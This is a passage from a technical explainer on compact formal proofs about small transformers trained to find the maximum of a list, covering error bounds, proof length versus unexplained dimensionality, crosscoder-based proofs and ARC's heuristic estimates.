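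The 57 lists are almost certainly among the 64 that repeat a single number, such as 50, 50, 50, 50. C tests these 64 lists without the relaxed direct path. Such a list should pass if the model copies its number correctly, and the average model correctly copies the 57 tokens from 7 to 63.

The results for longer lists mostly fit this explanation. With singular values alone for the direct path, the bound corresponds to about 52 lists of five numbers. For lists of ten with 64 tokens, it corresponds to about 33 lists when C approximates both circuits this way. Small maximums are rarer in longer lists, so those models probably learned to copy fewer small numbers. Lists of twenty are an exception, with an average bound of about 0.01%, far more than 64 lists out of 2¹²⁰. The standard deviation is several times the average, so a few of the models must pass some of the other tests.

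### Four small remainders in a row

EQKE is harder because it is a product of four matrices:

EQKE = E_q × Q × Kᵀ × Ēᵀ

To keep the errors small, Gross and colleagues first took the most prominent structure out of each matrix. They split each of the two embedding matrices into its first singular component in the QK circuit, one further component and a remainder, and split Q and K into one component and a remainder each. Expanding the product gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. In 35 of them, at least one factor has rank one, so the whole term has rank one and C can compute it with few operations. The last term is the product of the four remainders.

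In the mainline model this last term is small. Its largest entry is just over 1 and its largest spread is 1.85. That spread changes the difference between two scores by at most 0.33, or about a quarter of a token step. The average spread over all models is 1.99. A proof that could use this fact would lose almost nothing, but the researchers know these figures only because they multiplied the matrices out, which C is supposed to avoid.

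They tried several cheaper ways to bound it:

| Method | Limit on the spread | In token steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row-diff trick after multiplying some of the matrices | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four remainders, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Row-diff trick on all four remainders separately | 97 | 14 |
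| Frobenius norms of the four remainders, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

(The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. It is quick to compute and can't be smaller than the largest singular value.)

The largest singular values of the four remainders are only about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying these gives about 30, and the factor of √2 brings the limit to 43. The product of the matrices could reach this size only if each matrix mapped the direction it stretches most exactly onto the direction the next one stretches most. In the real model these directions don't line up, and the largest singular value of the product is only 7.6.

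The row-diff trick has the same problem with signs. Each entry of a matrix product here is a sum of 32 contributions. If they all have size 1 and random signs, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about √32, or 5.7. In the worst case they all have the same sign and the total is 32. Each multiplication can therefore increase the ratio of the worst case to the typical case by a factor of about 5.7. A product of four matrices involves three multiplications, so the ratio would be about 180. The actual ratio is 97 / 1.85, or about 52. It is smaller partly because 1.85 is the largest spread in any row, not a typical one.

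The discrepancy would be larger in a bigger network. With internal vectors of width 1,000, each multiplication would contribute a factor of about 32, and deeper networks have many more multiplications. In their slides, Gross and colleagues list the error's exponential growth with the number of layers as one of the open problems for scaling up these proofs.

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error. An error is structureless if it follows no known pattern. A pattern would help even if the error were larger, because C could compute the patterned part exactly, as it does with the 35 rank-one terms. Without one, C has to add up the contributions to determine whether they cancel. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why the noise stays small from layer to layer. If so, further study of the network would not shorten the proof.

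### What the errors do to the bounds

The average bounds for the models trained on lists of four are as follows. Every proof in the table uses the mean+diff trick.

| Proof | Cost of the QK circuit | Cost of the direct path | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic subcubic | v²d | v²d | 70.2% |
| Low-rank QK | vd² | v²d | 67.5% |
| Low-rank EU | v²d | vd | 63.3% |
| Low-rank QK and EU | vd² | vd | 61.0% |
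| Quadratic QK | vd | v²d | 31.6% |
| Quadratic QK and EU | vd | vd | 28.3% |

In the low-rank QK proofs, C can multiply the remainders in pairs, for instance E_q's with Q's and K's with Ē's, and then apply the row-diff trick once to the two products. The worst case then applies to only one of the three multiplications. This method gives the limit of 5.67 in the previous table and lowers accuracy by less than 3 points.

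The quadratic QK proofs must assume the worst case at every multiplication. They are called quadratic because of their growth rate, vd, the product of two of the model's dimensions. In the mainline model, a limit of 97 makes C subtract about 17 from the max token's lead, or 14 token steps. The required gap would grow from 3 or 4 to 17 or 18, leaving at most 29–32% of lists. This rough estimate is close to the average bound of 31.6%. Almost all of the loss comes from a term that changes the real scores by a quarter of a step.

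The usual tests in interpretability research would not detect any problem. Gross told Filan that replacing the QK circuit with its rank-one part seems to make the network slightly more accurate, so by those tests the rest of the circuit does nothing. In his seminar slides, Gross named unstructured noise as the remaining bottleneck for the approach, noted that most work glosses over it, and asked whether anyone wants the noise explained.

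### Comparing the remainders with random numbers

The entries of the four remainders look like random noise, and their distributions are close to normal. To test this, Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random values and multiplied the matrices together, repeating the process 100 times. In one version they drew the values from the remainders' own entries, and in another from a normal distribution. The largest spread averaged 1.31 in both, with a standard deviation of 0.13 or 0.14.

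The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders are not entirely random. The errors tend to be larger where both the query token and the attended token are large. Gross and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data. When the maximum of a random list is large, the next number down is usually further away, so a little noise in the scores is less likely to change the answer. Training therefore does less to remove noise there.

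A proof that treated the remainders as random would underestimate the largest spread by almost 30%, giving 1.31 instead of 1.85. That would hardly matter in this model, since both values are well under half a token step. In another network, a hidden pattern in the remainders could be more harmful, and a proof that assumed randomness would not reveal it.

The limits that take little computation are loose because ruling out a much worse pattern than the actual one would take C a lot of computation. The actual pattern doesn't explain the looseness. The row-diff trick uses only the sizes of the entries, so random remainders with entries of the same size would also give a limit of roughly 97, although their true spread would be about 1.3.

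The researchers also had very preliminary evidence from networks trained on modular addition. When they replaced the supposed noise in those networks with random values, the results got worse at about the same point as the proofs did. If that holds up, proofs would seldom fail just because they can't show that the unexplained part of a network is noise. More often, they would fail because the explanation left out something the network uses.

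### Why EVOU has to be multiplied out

None of these methods worked for EVOU, the table that describes copying. EQKE and EU are easy to approximate because their rows are so similar, but each row of EVOU must peak at a different answer.

A matrix that copied 64 tokens perfectly, with the same positive number along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, would have 64 equal singular values, so no rank-one matrix would approximate it well. EVOU can't have exactly this form, because it passes through vectors of width 32 and so has rank at most 32. The model nevertheless copies 64 tokens through this 32-dimensional space.

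This is possible even with far fewer dimensions. For example, suppose that attending to token t gave each answer w the logit

2tw − w² = t² − (t − w)²

The highest logit is always at w = t, so this rule copies every number. The matrix has rank two, because each entry is 2t times w plus −1 times w². If a model followed such a rule, one line of algebra would prove that it copies all 64 tokens, and C would only have to bound the model's deviations from the rule.

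The trained models don't follow this particular rule. It would put 61 and 63 equally far behind 62, but in the example from Gross's slides, 61 is 15.8 behind and 63 is 32 behind. Gross and colleagues say they failed to shorten this part of the proof partly because they didn't understand how the models copy through the smaller space.

The row-diff trick doesn't help much either. It shows that the differences within a row are small, which is what C must show for parts of the model that should have little effect. But for copying, C must show that one particular entry is much larger than the other 63. The trick could in principle give an upper bound on S, the harm done by attending to a smaller token, but C would still have to find the margin in the max token's own row.

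The problem can also be viewed geometrically, with the 64 columns of U as points in a 32-dimensional space and the model's vector for token t giving a direction in that space. The model copies t correctly if the point for t is the furthest in that direction. In February 2024, Gross listed a method based on the convex hull of these points (the smallest convex shape that contains them all) as work in progress. It would have reduced the computation needed to check the OV circuit to vd². The final version of the paper, from December, still describes the analysis as unfinished.

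As a result, every proof in the table of bounds includes a step that takes v²d operations, and none of them scales better overall than the basic subcubic proof. They also save little computation at the size of the Max-of-4 models, where they all take about 2²¹ or 2²² operations and the low-rank QK proof is among the longer ones.

### Removing the noise or sampling it

One proposed remedy is to change the model. If the remainders do nothing useful, further training could shrink them until even a worst-case bound on them is harmless. Gross suggested adding parts of the proof to the training objective as constraints, which would penalise a model for being hard to prove things about. By 2025 he was advising projects that tested whether fine-tuning (further training of an existing network) could reduce the noise enough for proofs to work. The guarantee would apply to the fine-tuned model, not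 the original.

This can only remove noise that has no function anywhere in the network. Gross told Filan that larger networks also contain a kind that is harder to remove, where one circuit's useful output is noise for another circuit. Training can't reduce that noise to zero without damaging the first circuit.

He compared this to a set of random vectors in a space with many dimensions. Any two of them are almost certainly close to perpendicular, so they hardly interfere. But proving this means checking every pair, and a faster general method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. He proposed choosing the vectors systematically instead of at random, so that a general rule limits how much any two can overlap. For a network, this would mean rearranging the weights so that what happens to work on average works by design.

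Filan suggested leaving the model unchanged and having C compute a random sample of the product's entries to check that they are small. In the Max-of-4 models, one entry of the four-matrix product takes about 2,000 multiplications, so 50 entries take about 100,000, compared with 262,000 for the whole matrix. In the larger model from the first table, 50 entries would take about 100 million multiplications and the whole matrix about 2.6 trillion.

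A sample of 50 entries out of 4,096 would miss a single large one almost 99% of the time, so the result would hold only with a certain probability. When several paths through a network share the same matrices, it is also unclear whether C can treat the samples for different paths as independent. Gross thought the idea was promising and said he had been looking for a collaborator, but he had not yet worked out what bounds the method would give.

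## The measured bounds and what they say about understanding

Gross and colleagues ran all 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 models trained on lists of four. These are the average results for brute force, the cubic proof and the best subcubic proof:

| Proof | Growth rate | Operations | Average bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(K+1)·K·d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
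| Cubic | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Best subcubic | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

(Unexplained dimensions are the values that a proof has to compute because nothing in its argument predicts them.)

A proof that used no understanding of the model could certify almost no accuracy with so little computation. One run of the model takes about 67,600 operations, so 2²¹ operations are enough to run it on 31 lists, and 2²⁵ are enough for about 500. If the model got all of those lists right, the proof would certify an accuracy of 0.0002% or 0.003%, respectively.

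Brute force gives the exact accuracy, so the shortfall in the other two rows comes entirely from the proofs. For lists of four, C could get the exact accuracy by running the cubic proof and then running the model on the roughly 790,000 lists that the proof leaves out. This would take about 5% of the computation that brute force takes. It is impractical for lists of twenty, because even a small share of 2¹²⁰ lists is far too many to run.

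### Figures from earlier versions

The table uses the final version of the paper, from December 2024. Earlier versions gave higher bounds for the same proofs, and readers may still come across them:

| Proof (lists of four) | Earlier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 98.45% | 95.3% |
| Best subcubic | 83.2% | 70.2% |
| Subcubic without the mean+diff trick | 75.8% | 34.9% |
| Low-rank QK | 79.7% | 67.5% |
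| Low-rank EU | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Low-rank QK and EU | 62.7% | 61.0% |

Gross and colleagues give no reason for the change. The models' true accuracy is 99.92% in both versions.

The revision affects some of the conclusions. The mean+diff trick raises the subcubic bound by about 35 points in the final figures, compared with about 7 in the earlier ones. Approximating the direct path now lowers the bound by 7 points instead of 17. The cubic proof still certifies a much higher accuracy than any subcubic proof.

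The estimate for brute force also changed, from 2⁴⁰ operations to 2⁴⁷, again without a stated reason. Only the lower figure agrees with a direct count of the steps in the forward pass. With the higher figure, brute force takes about 4 million times as much computation as the cubic proof.

### Longer lists and a larger vocabulary

The same proofs work for other list lengths and vocabularies. Gross and colleagues ran them on the 604 models they trained for larger problems. The figures after ± are standard deviations across models.

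| List length K | Vocabulary v | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Subcubic operations | Subcubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²¹ | 70.2 ± 3.3% |
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1 ± 1.1% | 2²² | 70.5 ± 3.1% |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4 ± 2.1% | 2²³ | 67.4 ± 2.8% |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2 ± 1.2% | 2²⁴ | 62.2 ± 3.1% |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4 ± 4.0% | 2²⁴ | 56.1 ± 4.3% |

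Even for lists of twenty, the cubic proof runs in under two minutes. For an average model, it certifies correct answers on about 1.2 × 10³⁶ lists. The operation counts grow roughly as the formulas predict. Lengthening the list from four numbers to twenty multiplies K² by 25 and the cubic proof's operations by about 16 (both counts are rounded to a power of two), while the brute-force count rises by a factor of 2¹⁰¹. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the cubic proof's operations by 8.

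The cubic bound for lists of twenty is the strongest result in the paper. For lists of four, anyone could test the model on every possible list, so a proof only saves computation. For lists of twenty, the only alternative to a proof is sampling, which gives an estimated average accuracy of 99.5% but guarantees nothing about the lists outside the sample. The cubic bound is about 11 points lower, but it covers every list.

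Both bounds fall as lists get longer, but the subcubic bound falls less than one might fear, given that the same gap excludes a larger share of long lists. To compare the settings, one can ask what single gap, used for every group, would leave the same share of lists as the measured bound (own calculation):

| List length (64 tokens) | Subcubic bound | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.2% | 6.4 |
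| 5 | 70.5% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 67.4% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 56.1% | 2.8 |

If the equivalent gap had stayed at 6.4, the bound for lists of twenty would be about 17%. The models trained on longer lists therefore probably separate neighbouring numbers more sharply.

The proofs that skip the matrix multiplications show the same pattern. Approximating both the QK circuit and the direct path by the low-rank methods lowers the bound by 9 points for lists of four but by only 3.5 points for lists of twenty. With the quadratic methods, which take the least compute, used for both, the bound rises from 28.3% for lists of four to 33.5% for five and 39.0% for ten, then falls to 32.1% for twenty. If attention scores rise more steeply from one token to the next, an error of a given size corresponds to fewer token steps, and C can use a narrower gap.

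### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

To test whether short proofs correlate with understanding, Gross and colleagues measured understanding using a quantity they call unexplained dimensionality, which Lawrence Chan devised. It is the number of free values that would still be needed to describe the model's behaviour if everything the proof assumes about its structure were true.

To calculate it, one divides the proof's treatment of the model into white boxes and black boxes. A white box is structure that the proof builds in, for example that the attention scores are close to a rank-one table, or that all sufficiently small tokens can share one worst case. A black box is a function that C evaluates for every input it can receive. Its dimensionality is the number of values needed to write the function down, so a function that assigns two numbers to each of 64 tokens has 2 × 64 = 128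 dimensions. The figure for the whole proof is the sum of the black boxes' dimensionalities.

In the brute-force proof, the model is one large black box that takes any of 64⁴ lists and returns 64 logits:

64⁴ × 64 = 2³⁰

This is about a billion values.

The five matrices in the cubic proof have 12,800 entries in total, which the table rounds to 2¹⁴. The low-rank QK proof replaces the 4,096 entries of EQKE with 128 numbers that define a rank-one table, plus a limit on the error. Its figure is 2¹², about the size of EVOU alone. For lists of twenty, the brute-force figure rises to 2¹²⁶, but the cubic figure stays at 2¹⁴ because a longer list adds only a few rows and columns to the two position matrices.

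### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

Gross and colleagues plotted the length of each proof against its unexplained dimensionality and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call the correlation suggestive, which seems about right.

The trend rests mostly on three clusters. Brute force is far from everything else, the cubic proof is a single point, and the subcubic proofs all fall between 2²¹ and 2²² operations and between 2¹² and 2¹³ unexplained dimensions. Within the subcubic cluster, the trend can reverse. The low-rank QK proof has half as many unexplained dimensions as the basic subcubic proof but takes about twice as many operations, though its savings would appear in a model with a much larger vocabulary. Approximating the direct path as well raises the number of unexplained dimensions from 2¹² back to 2¹³.

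Part of the correlation is also built into the definition. If a proof has to evaluate a billion values one by one, it takes at least a billion operations. So a proof can only be short if it has few unexplained dimensions, regardless of the model or who wrote the proof. The experiment also showed that people could find structure that let them remove most of those dimensions and still prove a useful bound.

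Most of the drop in unexplained dimensions, from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁴, comes from splitting the model into five matrices and proving that lists with few different tokens are the worst cases. Both steps are valid for any weights. An untrained network of the same design would also have 2¹⁴ unexplained dimensions under the cubic proof, though its bound would be close to zero. The model has only 8,320 weights, so anyone who knows the architecture can describe it completely with about 2¹³ numbers. The much smaller drop from 2¹⁴ to 2¹² comes from what these particular models learned.

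Gross and colleagues make a similar point about their own work. For most of the proofs, they needed only rather general facts, for instance that some output varies more with one token than with another. In their view, a proof first contains something like an account of *how* the model attends to the maximum when it has to do without the full table of attention scores. C then relies on a single direction that ranks tokens by size. (The gap in the basic subcubic proof already depends on larger tokens getting more attention, but there C can look up the scores themselves.)

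Even the shortest proofs do not use everything the researchers noticed. A person explaining the model would mention early on that the query token hardly affects attention and that the scores rise almost linearly with size. No proof in the paper needs either fact, so Gross and colleagues note in a footnote that one can't expect an automated search for compact proofs to discover them. This weakens the case for using proof length to grade explanations, at least at these lengths, because even the shortest proofs do not require the simplest description of the mechanism.

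The best qualitative evidence that understanding a model helps shorten proofs about it is EVOU, which handles copying. Copying is both the part of the model the researchers understood least and the part of the proof they could not shorten. There would be no reason to expect this overlap if understanding were irrelevant to proof length. But this is one example, and the same people lacked both the explanation and the shorter proof, so these may not be separate failures.

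A more basic limit is that such an experiment cannot establish that short proofs *need* understanding. That would require ruling out a short proof with a good bound that someone found without understanding, perhaps by automated search, and Gross and colleagues did not try to do this. They tested strategies they had designed after studying the models, and 100 of the 102 combine the same few components. These strategies are not a random sample of possible proofs, so the number of points on the plot is weak evidence that the pattern is general.

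The strategies are also not always the best of their kind. With 128 tokens and lists of ten, the proof that approximates only the QK circuit by the quadratic method has an average bound of 35.0%. The proof that also approximates the direct path reaches 38.4%, although C has less information about the model. A program given the exact direct path could always use the approximation instead, so it should never have to do worse. The difference must come from how the researchers combined the parts, and it is larger than some of the differences one might want to attribute to understanding.

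### What the proofs reveal about the models

The converse claim is that if a short proof gives a good bound, the model must really have the structure the proof relies on. Gross and colleagues give the direct path as an example. Replacing every row of EU with the average row hardly changes the bound, so the direct path's output depends very little on the query token.

The paper suggests systematically running many proof strategies on a model, seeing which gives the tightest bound, and inferring from that where the structure is. For example, the row-diff trick has a plain version and versions that first remove whatever the query tokens have in common. If the plain version gives a looser bound on the direct path, the embedding must have a sizeable component that all query tokens share and that the unembedding fails to filter out.

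In the mainline model, for example, subtracting the average from the remainders of the QK circuit lowers the row-diff bound on their spread only from 5.67 to 5.66. The change is so small that the remainders can't have much of an average left, and a direct calculation confirms that the average row has a length of only 0.025.

These findings are all correct, but none is new. The vertical bands in the heat map of EU already show that the direct path favours the same answers for every query token. Gross and colleagues say that the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights, and they leave that to better techniques. The proofs did add a check on the size of each effect. A heat map can suggest that the query token makes little difference, but it can't show that the difference is too small to change the answer on most lists.

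The researchers worked on this model in the usual order. They inspected the matrices, understood most of what they saw, and then wrote proofs. Max-of-K is too simple a task to show whether someone could learn from a proof about a network that nobody has yet interpreted, because researchers can understand most of the model by ordinary inspection before they write one.

### Why more understanding goes with lower bounds

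Across all the strategies, the proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Brute force uses no understanding and has the best bound, while the low-rank QK proof leaves far fewer dimensions unexplained and has a bound of only 67.5%.

Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend holds inside every group but reverses when someone pools the groups. The groups here are proofs of similar length. Among these, using more of what is true about the model gives a better bound:

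| Subcubic proofs (lists of four) | Operations | Without the extra insight | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic subcubic, mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 70.2% |
| Low-rank QK, better treatment of the error | 2²² | 28.4% | 67.5% |

The reversal arises because the researchers used their understanding of the models both to shorten the proofs, which lowers the bound, and to recover part of that loss. Pooling the strategies mixes these two effects, and the first is larger. A fair comparison has to use proofs of the same length.

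Unexplained dimensionality doesn't capture the second use. The subcubic proof has 2¹³ unexplained dimensions with or without the mean+diff trick, yet the trick doubles the bound. The measure reflects how much a proof compresses the model's behaviour, but the accuracy of the compressed description shows up only in the bound.

Gross and colleagues offer two ways to interpret a low bound. The first is that compression loses information unless the model is exactly compressible, so a shorter proof will usually have a weaker bound however good the understanding behind it. The second is that a proof's length and bound together measure how well people understand the model. If so, the poor bounds suggest gaps in that understanding. Gross and colleagues expect the bounds to improve as interpretability tools do, and they maintain that the difficulties with proofs are difficulties with understanding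 networks.

Further study will tighten the bound if someone has overlooked a pattern, but not if the unexplained part has no structure, and we can't tell from the bound alone which is the case. For the quadratic QK proofs, the bound is low even though the real error is tiny and the explanation was nearly right.

### Different models under the same proof

Gross and colleagues also kept the proof fixed and compared the 151 models, which avoids the problem of pooling. Some of the subcubic proofs treat EQKE as a rank-one table, a description that is more faithful for some models than for others. The ratio of EQKE's first singular value to its second indicates how faithful it is. The ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130. If faithful explanations give better bounds, models with a higher ratio should do better under the same proof.

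They do. The trend is clearest for the proofs that limit the error by its largest singular value, and there the fitted line for lists of four is

bound / true accuracy = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

with an R² of 0.41, so differences in the ratio account for 41% of the variation between models. The other settings give similar lines:

| List length K | Vocabulary v | Gain per 100 added to the ratio | R² |
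|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2.0 points | 0.41 |
| 5 | 64 | 1.5 points | 0.37 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.7 points | 0.23 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9 points | 0.42 |
| 20 | 64 | 1.0 points | 0.22 |

The slope is positive in all five settings, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect is modest. For lists of four, a model whose ratio is one standard deviation above average gains about 2.6 points.

It is also close to what the proof's arithmetic predicts. The first singular value varies by only about 5% between models and the second by more than 20%, so the ratio of the first to the second mostly tracks the second. These proofs subtract a quarter of the second singular value from the max token's lead in attention. Suppose the second singular value falls from 13 to 10 while the first stays at 7,800. The ratio rises from 600 to 780, and the fitted line predicts that the bound will rise by 3.6 points.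 The amount subtracted falls from 3.25 to 2.5, which is equivalent to 0.6 of a token step. One step of the gap changes the share of remaining lists by about 5 points in this range, so the bound should rise by about 3 points.

The regression therefore confirms that the proofs respond to the size of the error as designed. It is weaker evidence for a general law about faithfulness, since the quantity on the horizontal axis is nearly the same as one C uses to compute the bound. A harder test would measure faithfulness independently, for instance by ablation, and check whether it predicts the bound.

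Even so, the comparison has one advantage over the plot of 102 strategies. Every model goes through the same program, so no choice by the researchers can favour one over another.

### Evidence from other networks

Max-of-K models have no MLP layers and solve a simple task, so it matters whether the pattern appears in other models. The clearest support comes from networks trained on group operations, which include modular addition. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, a more detailed explanation of those networks gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. Comparing bounds at the same length guards against Simpson's paradox, and the result agreed with the Max-of-K result. Yip and colleagues applied compact proofs to modular addition in 2024. But these networks are also small and trained on exact mathematical tasks, and some of the same researchers worked on Max-of-K.

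*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, from June 2026, moves to small language models that write children's stories. It builds its proofs from a second network called a crosscoder, which learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model at once with a single short list of active features. The same procedure would turn any crosscoder into a proof. The bound applies to the model's loss on a dataset, so unlike the Max-of-K bounds, it would not cover every possible input.

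For the whole model, the bound is vacuous: it rules out nothing. The structure of the argument makes it easy to see why. Let ε be the limit on the crosscoder's error before some layer, and let L be the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. Then the limit after the layer is

L × ε + the new error made at this layer

The proof has to apply this at every layer, each time assuming that the layer amplifies the existing error as much as possible. The errors compound much as they do in the QK circuit, but across the whole network. For a single MLP layer, the bound is not vacuous.

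The researchers had not expected a useful bound for the whole model, because a list of features leaves out how the features combine. They used the failed proof to find where the explanation falls short. At each neuron of an MLP layer, their proof keeps the feature with the largest effect and counts the effects of all the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the leading feature accounts for only 30% of the total effect on average. When they trained crosscoders with a penalty on the other features' effects, that share rose to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one test on a middle layer, they deleted everything but the leading feature at each neuron. A crosscoder trained with the penalty kept 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

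This outcome is more useful than a bound of zero suggests. The proof led to a specific, measurable flaw in the explanation, and reducing that flaw produced an explanation that left less unexplained. However, the outcome doesn't confirm the pattern from Max-of-K. Because every bound for the full model is vacuous, we can't tell whether a better explanation would give a better bound.

Researchers who interpret language models often derive their explanations from a stand-in, a network with sparse, labelled features that imitates one part of the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used formal verification to certify how far such stand-ins can deviate from the original when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. They handled each layer separately because their verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model.

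They did not measure the length of their proofs, so their results can't show whether short proofs need understanding. They offer a way to interpret a loose bound, though. For each layer of GPT-2, they computed a certified upper limit on how far the layer's stand-in could deviate from it, and also searched for inputs that made the deviation as large as possible. In later layers, both the certified limit and the largest deviation the search found were higher. The stand-ins for those layers are therefore less faithful, and a loose verifier can't fully explain the higher limits. If only the certified limit had risen, the cause could have been a loose worst-case bound, as in the QK circuit of the Max-of-4 models.

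Ladner and Althoff then retrained one stand-in with a penalty based on the certified limit. The limit fell by about 90%, and the number of active features per input fell by 81%, to about 14. Here the description that was easier to verify was also shorter, as the argument from compact proofs would predict. But the retraining changed the explanation to make it easier to verify, and proving things about the underlying model remained as hard as before.

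## Estimates and probabilistic bounds in place of worst-case proofs

The remainders in the QK circuit hardly affect the model, but allowing for them removes most of the accuracy bound in the proofs that use the least compute. ARC takes difficulties like this as a reason to give up on proof for large networks. A proof has to cover every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those that have nothing to do with how the network gets its answers. Each of these becomes an error term, and the proof has to allow for its worst-case value.

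To avoid assuming the worst case, a proof would have to show that the error terms follow no harmful pattern. ARC argues that proving a lack of structure is hard even in pure mathematics. The decimal digits of π look random, and mathematicians expect a tenth of them to be zeros, but they considered a proof out of reach when ARC wrote in 2024. The same was true of the outputs of certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data by fixed rules. A large network contains far more arithmetic than either, so ARC expects the same obstacle to come up throughout a proof about one.

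### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

ARC's alternative to a worst-case proof, a heuristic explanation, treats quantities as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation between them, and gives a best guess on that basis. For example, its estimate for the share of zeros among the decimal digits of π is 1/10.

ARC illustrates how such a guess should change with the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, the best guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which raises the guess to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings the guess back to 90. After all twenty digits have been calculated, the guess is the exact total. A proof that used only the first two digits could show only that the total lies between 9 and 171.

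ARC wants its estimates to respect proofs. If an argument proves a quantity lies between two limits, an estimate that uses the argument should lie between them too. A program that produces such estimates would generalise a proof checker, because it would also accept arguments that fall short of proof.

A disadvantage of a heuristic estimate is that, unlike a correct proof, it can change when someone finds a pattern it left out. For example, treating the remainders in the QK circuit as random understates their largest spread, so the estimate would have to rise once someone pointed out the pattern in them. ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure.

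Researchers also have no agreed rules for judging heuristic arguments. ARC has proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could correct any error it predicted. ARC tried to formalize this requirement in two ways, found problems with both, and left the question open. Anyone can check a proof against fixed rules of logic, but a dispute about a heuristic estimate may depend on whether it was reasonable to treat two things as independent.

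Proofs and estimates can be combined. Gross told Filan that he thinks of heuristic arguments as proofs about the structured parts of a network, with random defaults or sampling for the rest, though he added that ARC sees them differently. In the Max-of-4 models, one could prove what follows from the rank-one part of the attention table and estimate the effect of the remainders.

ARC also has a measure of how much an explanation explains, called surprise accounting. A proof's length and its bound are in different units, so there is no obvious way to say whether a bound of 95.3% from a proof that takes 2²⁵ operations is better than 70.2% from one that takes 2²¹. Surprise accounting measures both sides in bits. It adds up how many things had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work, and how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. ARC's example is a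 circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all come up heads, or 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), and the total falls to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE. Checking this against the gates adds 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise. The best explanation here is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that to be true in general.

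### An estimate for lists of ten

Wu applied the heuristic approach to a model that finds the maximum of ten numbers, with the usual 64 tokens and vectors of width 32. Without running the model on any list, the program works out from the weights how quantities such as the attention on the max token vary over random lists. It stores each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the values from lowest to highest.

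To combine two quantities, the program assumes they are independent. It computes all 100 combinations of their stored values, sorts the results and averages them in groups of ten, so the new quantity is also stored as ten numbers, however many lists it summarizes.

For each possible max token, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Fix the query token as well. Look up the attention scores in EQKE and EQKP, and work out how the score of the max token and the score of a random smaller token are distributed. Apart from the rounding into bins, this step is exact.
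2. Convert the scores into attention weights. If X is the max token's weight before softmax divides by the total, its share of the attention is X / (X + Y₁ + … + Y₉), where the Ys belong to the other nine tokens. The program treats all ten as independent. It then averages over the query tokens, according to how likely each one is.
3. Estimate each of the 64 logits by adding the contributions of the max token, the other nine tokens and the direct path, again as if they were independent.
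4. Convert the logits into probabilities and take the average probability of the right answer.

A weighted average over the 64 possible max tokens gives the final estimate.

Some of these assumptions are false. In the third step, the program treats the attention that a smaller token receives as independent of what the token adds to the logits, but both depend on which token it is. For example, a 62 takes a lot of attention from a 63 and also pushes the model towards the answer 62. A proof would have to bound the effect of ignoring this connection, but Wu's estimator ignores it on the presumption that the effect is small.

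For the trained model, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. For comparison, the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues certifies an average of 91.4% for their own models of this size.

These figures measure different things, however. Wu estimated the average probability that the model puts on the right answer, so a list on which that probability is 60% counts as 0.6, not 1. This makes little difference here, because when a model is wrong, it puts a probability of at most one half on the right answer. An average of 0.99990 therefore means that it gets at most 0.02% of the lists wrong.

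The choice of lists matters more. Wu considered only lists of ten different numbers, which make up 48% of all lists of ten (own calculation). This leaves out every list with a repeated runner-up, such as one with several 62s and a single 63. Attention is most likely to fail on these lists.

A close match on one well-trained model is also weak evidence for the method, because guessing 99.9% without looking at the weights would have been almost as close. In a harder second test, Wu added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight, repeating this to get 100 models of varying accuracy. The estimates of their accuracy were too high by 2.5 percentage points on average. Using more bins always lowered the estimate, so part of the error probably comes from the rounding.

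This estimator's errors are more worrying than a proof's because they tend to overstate a model's accuracy, whereas a proof can only understate it.

The estimate takes about three seconds. Its cost grows as

O(v³ + v² log K × b² log b)

where b is the number of bins and the width d grows in step with v. The v³ comes from multiplying out the matrices, which takes v²d steps. The estimator therefore scales much like the basic subcubic proof, and better with the length of the list.

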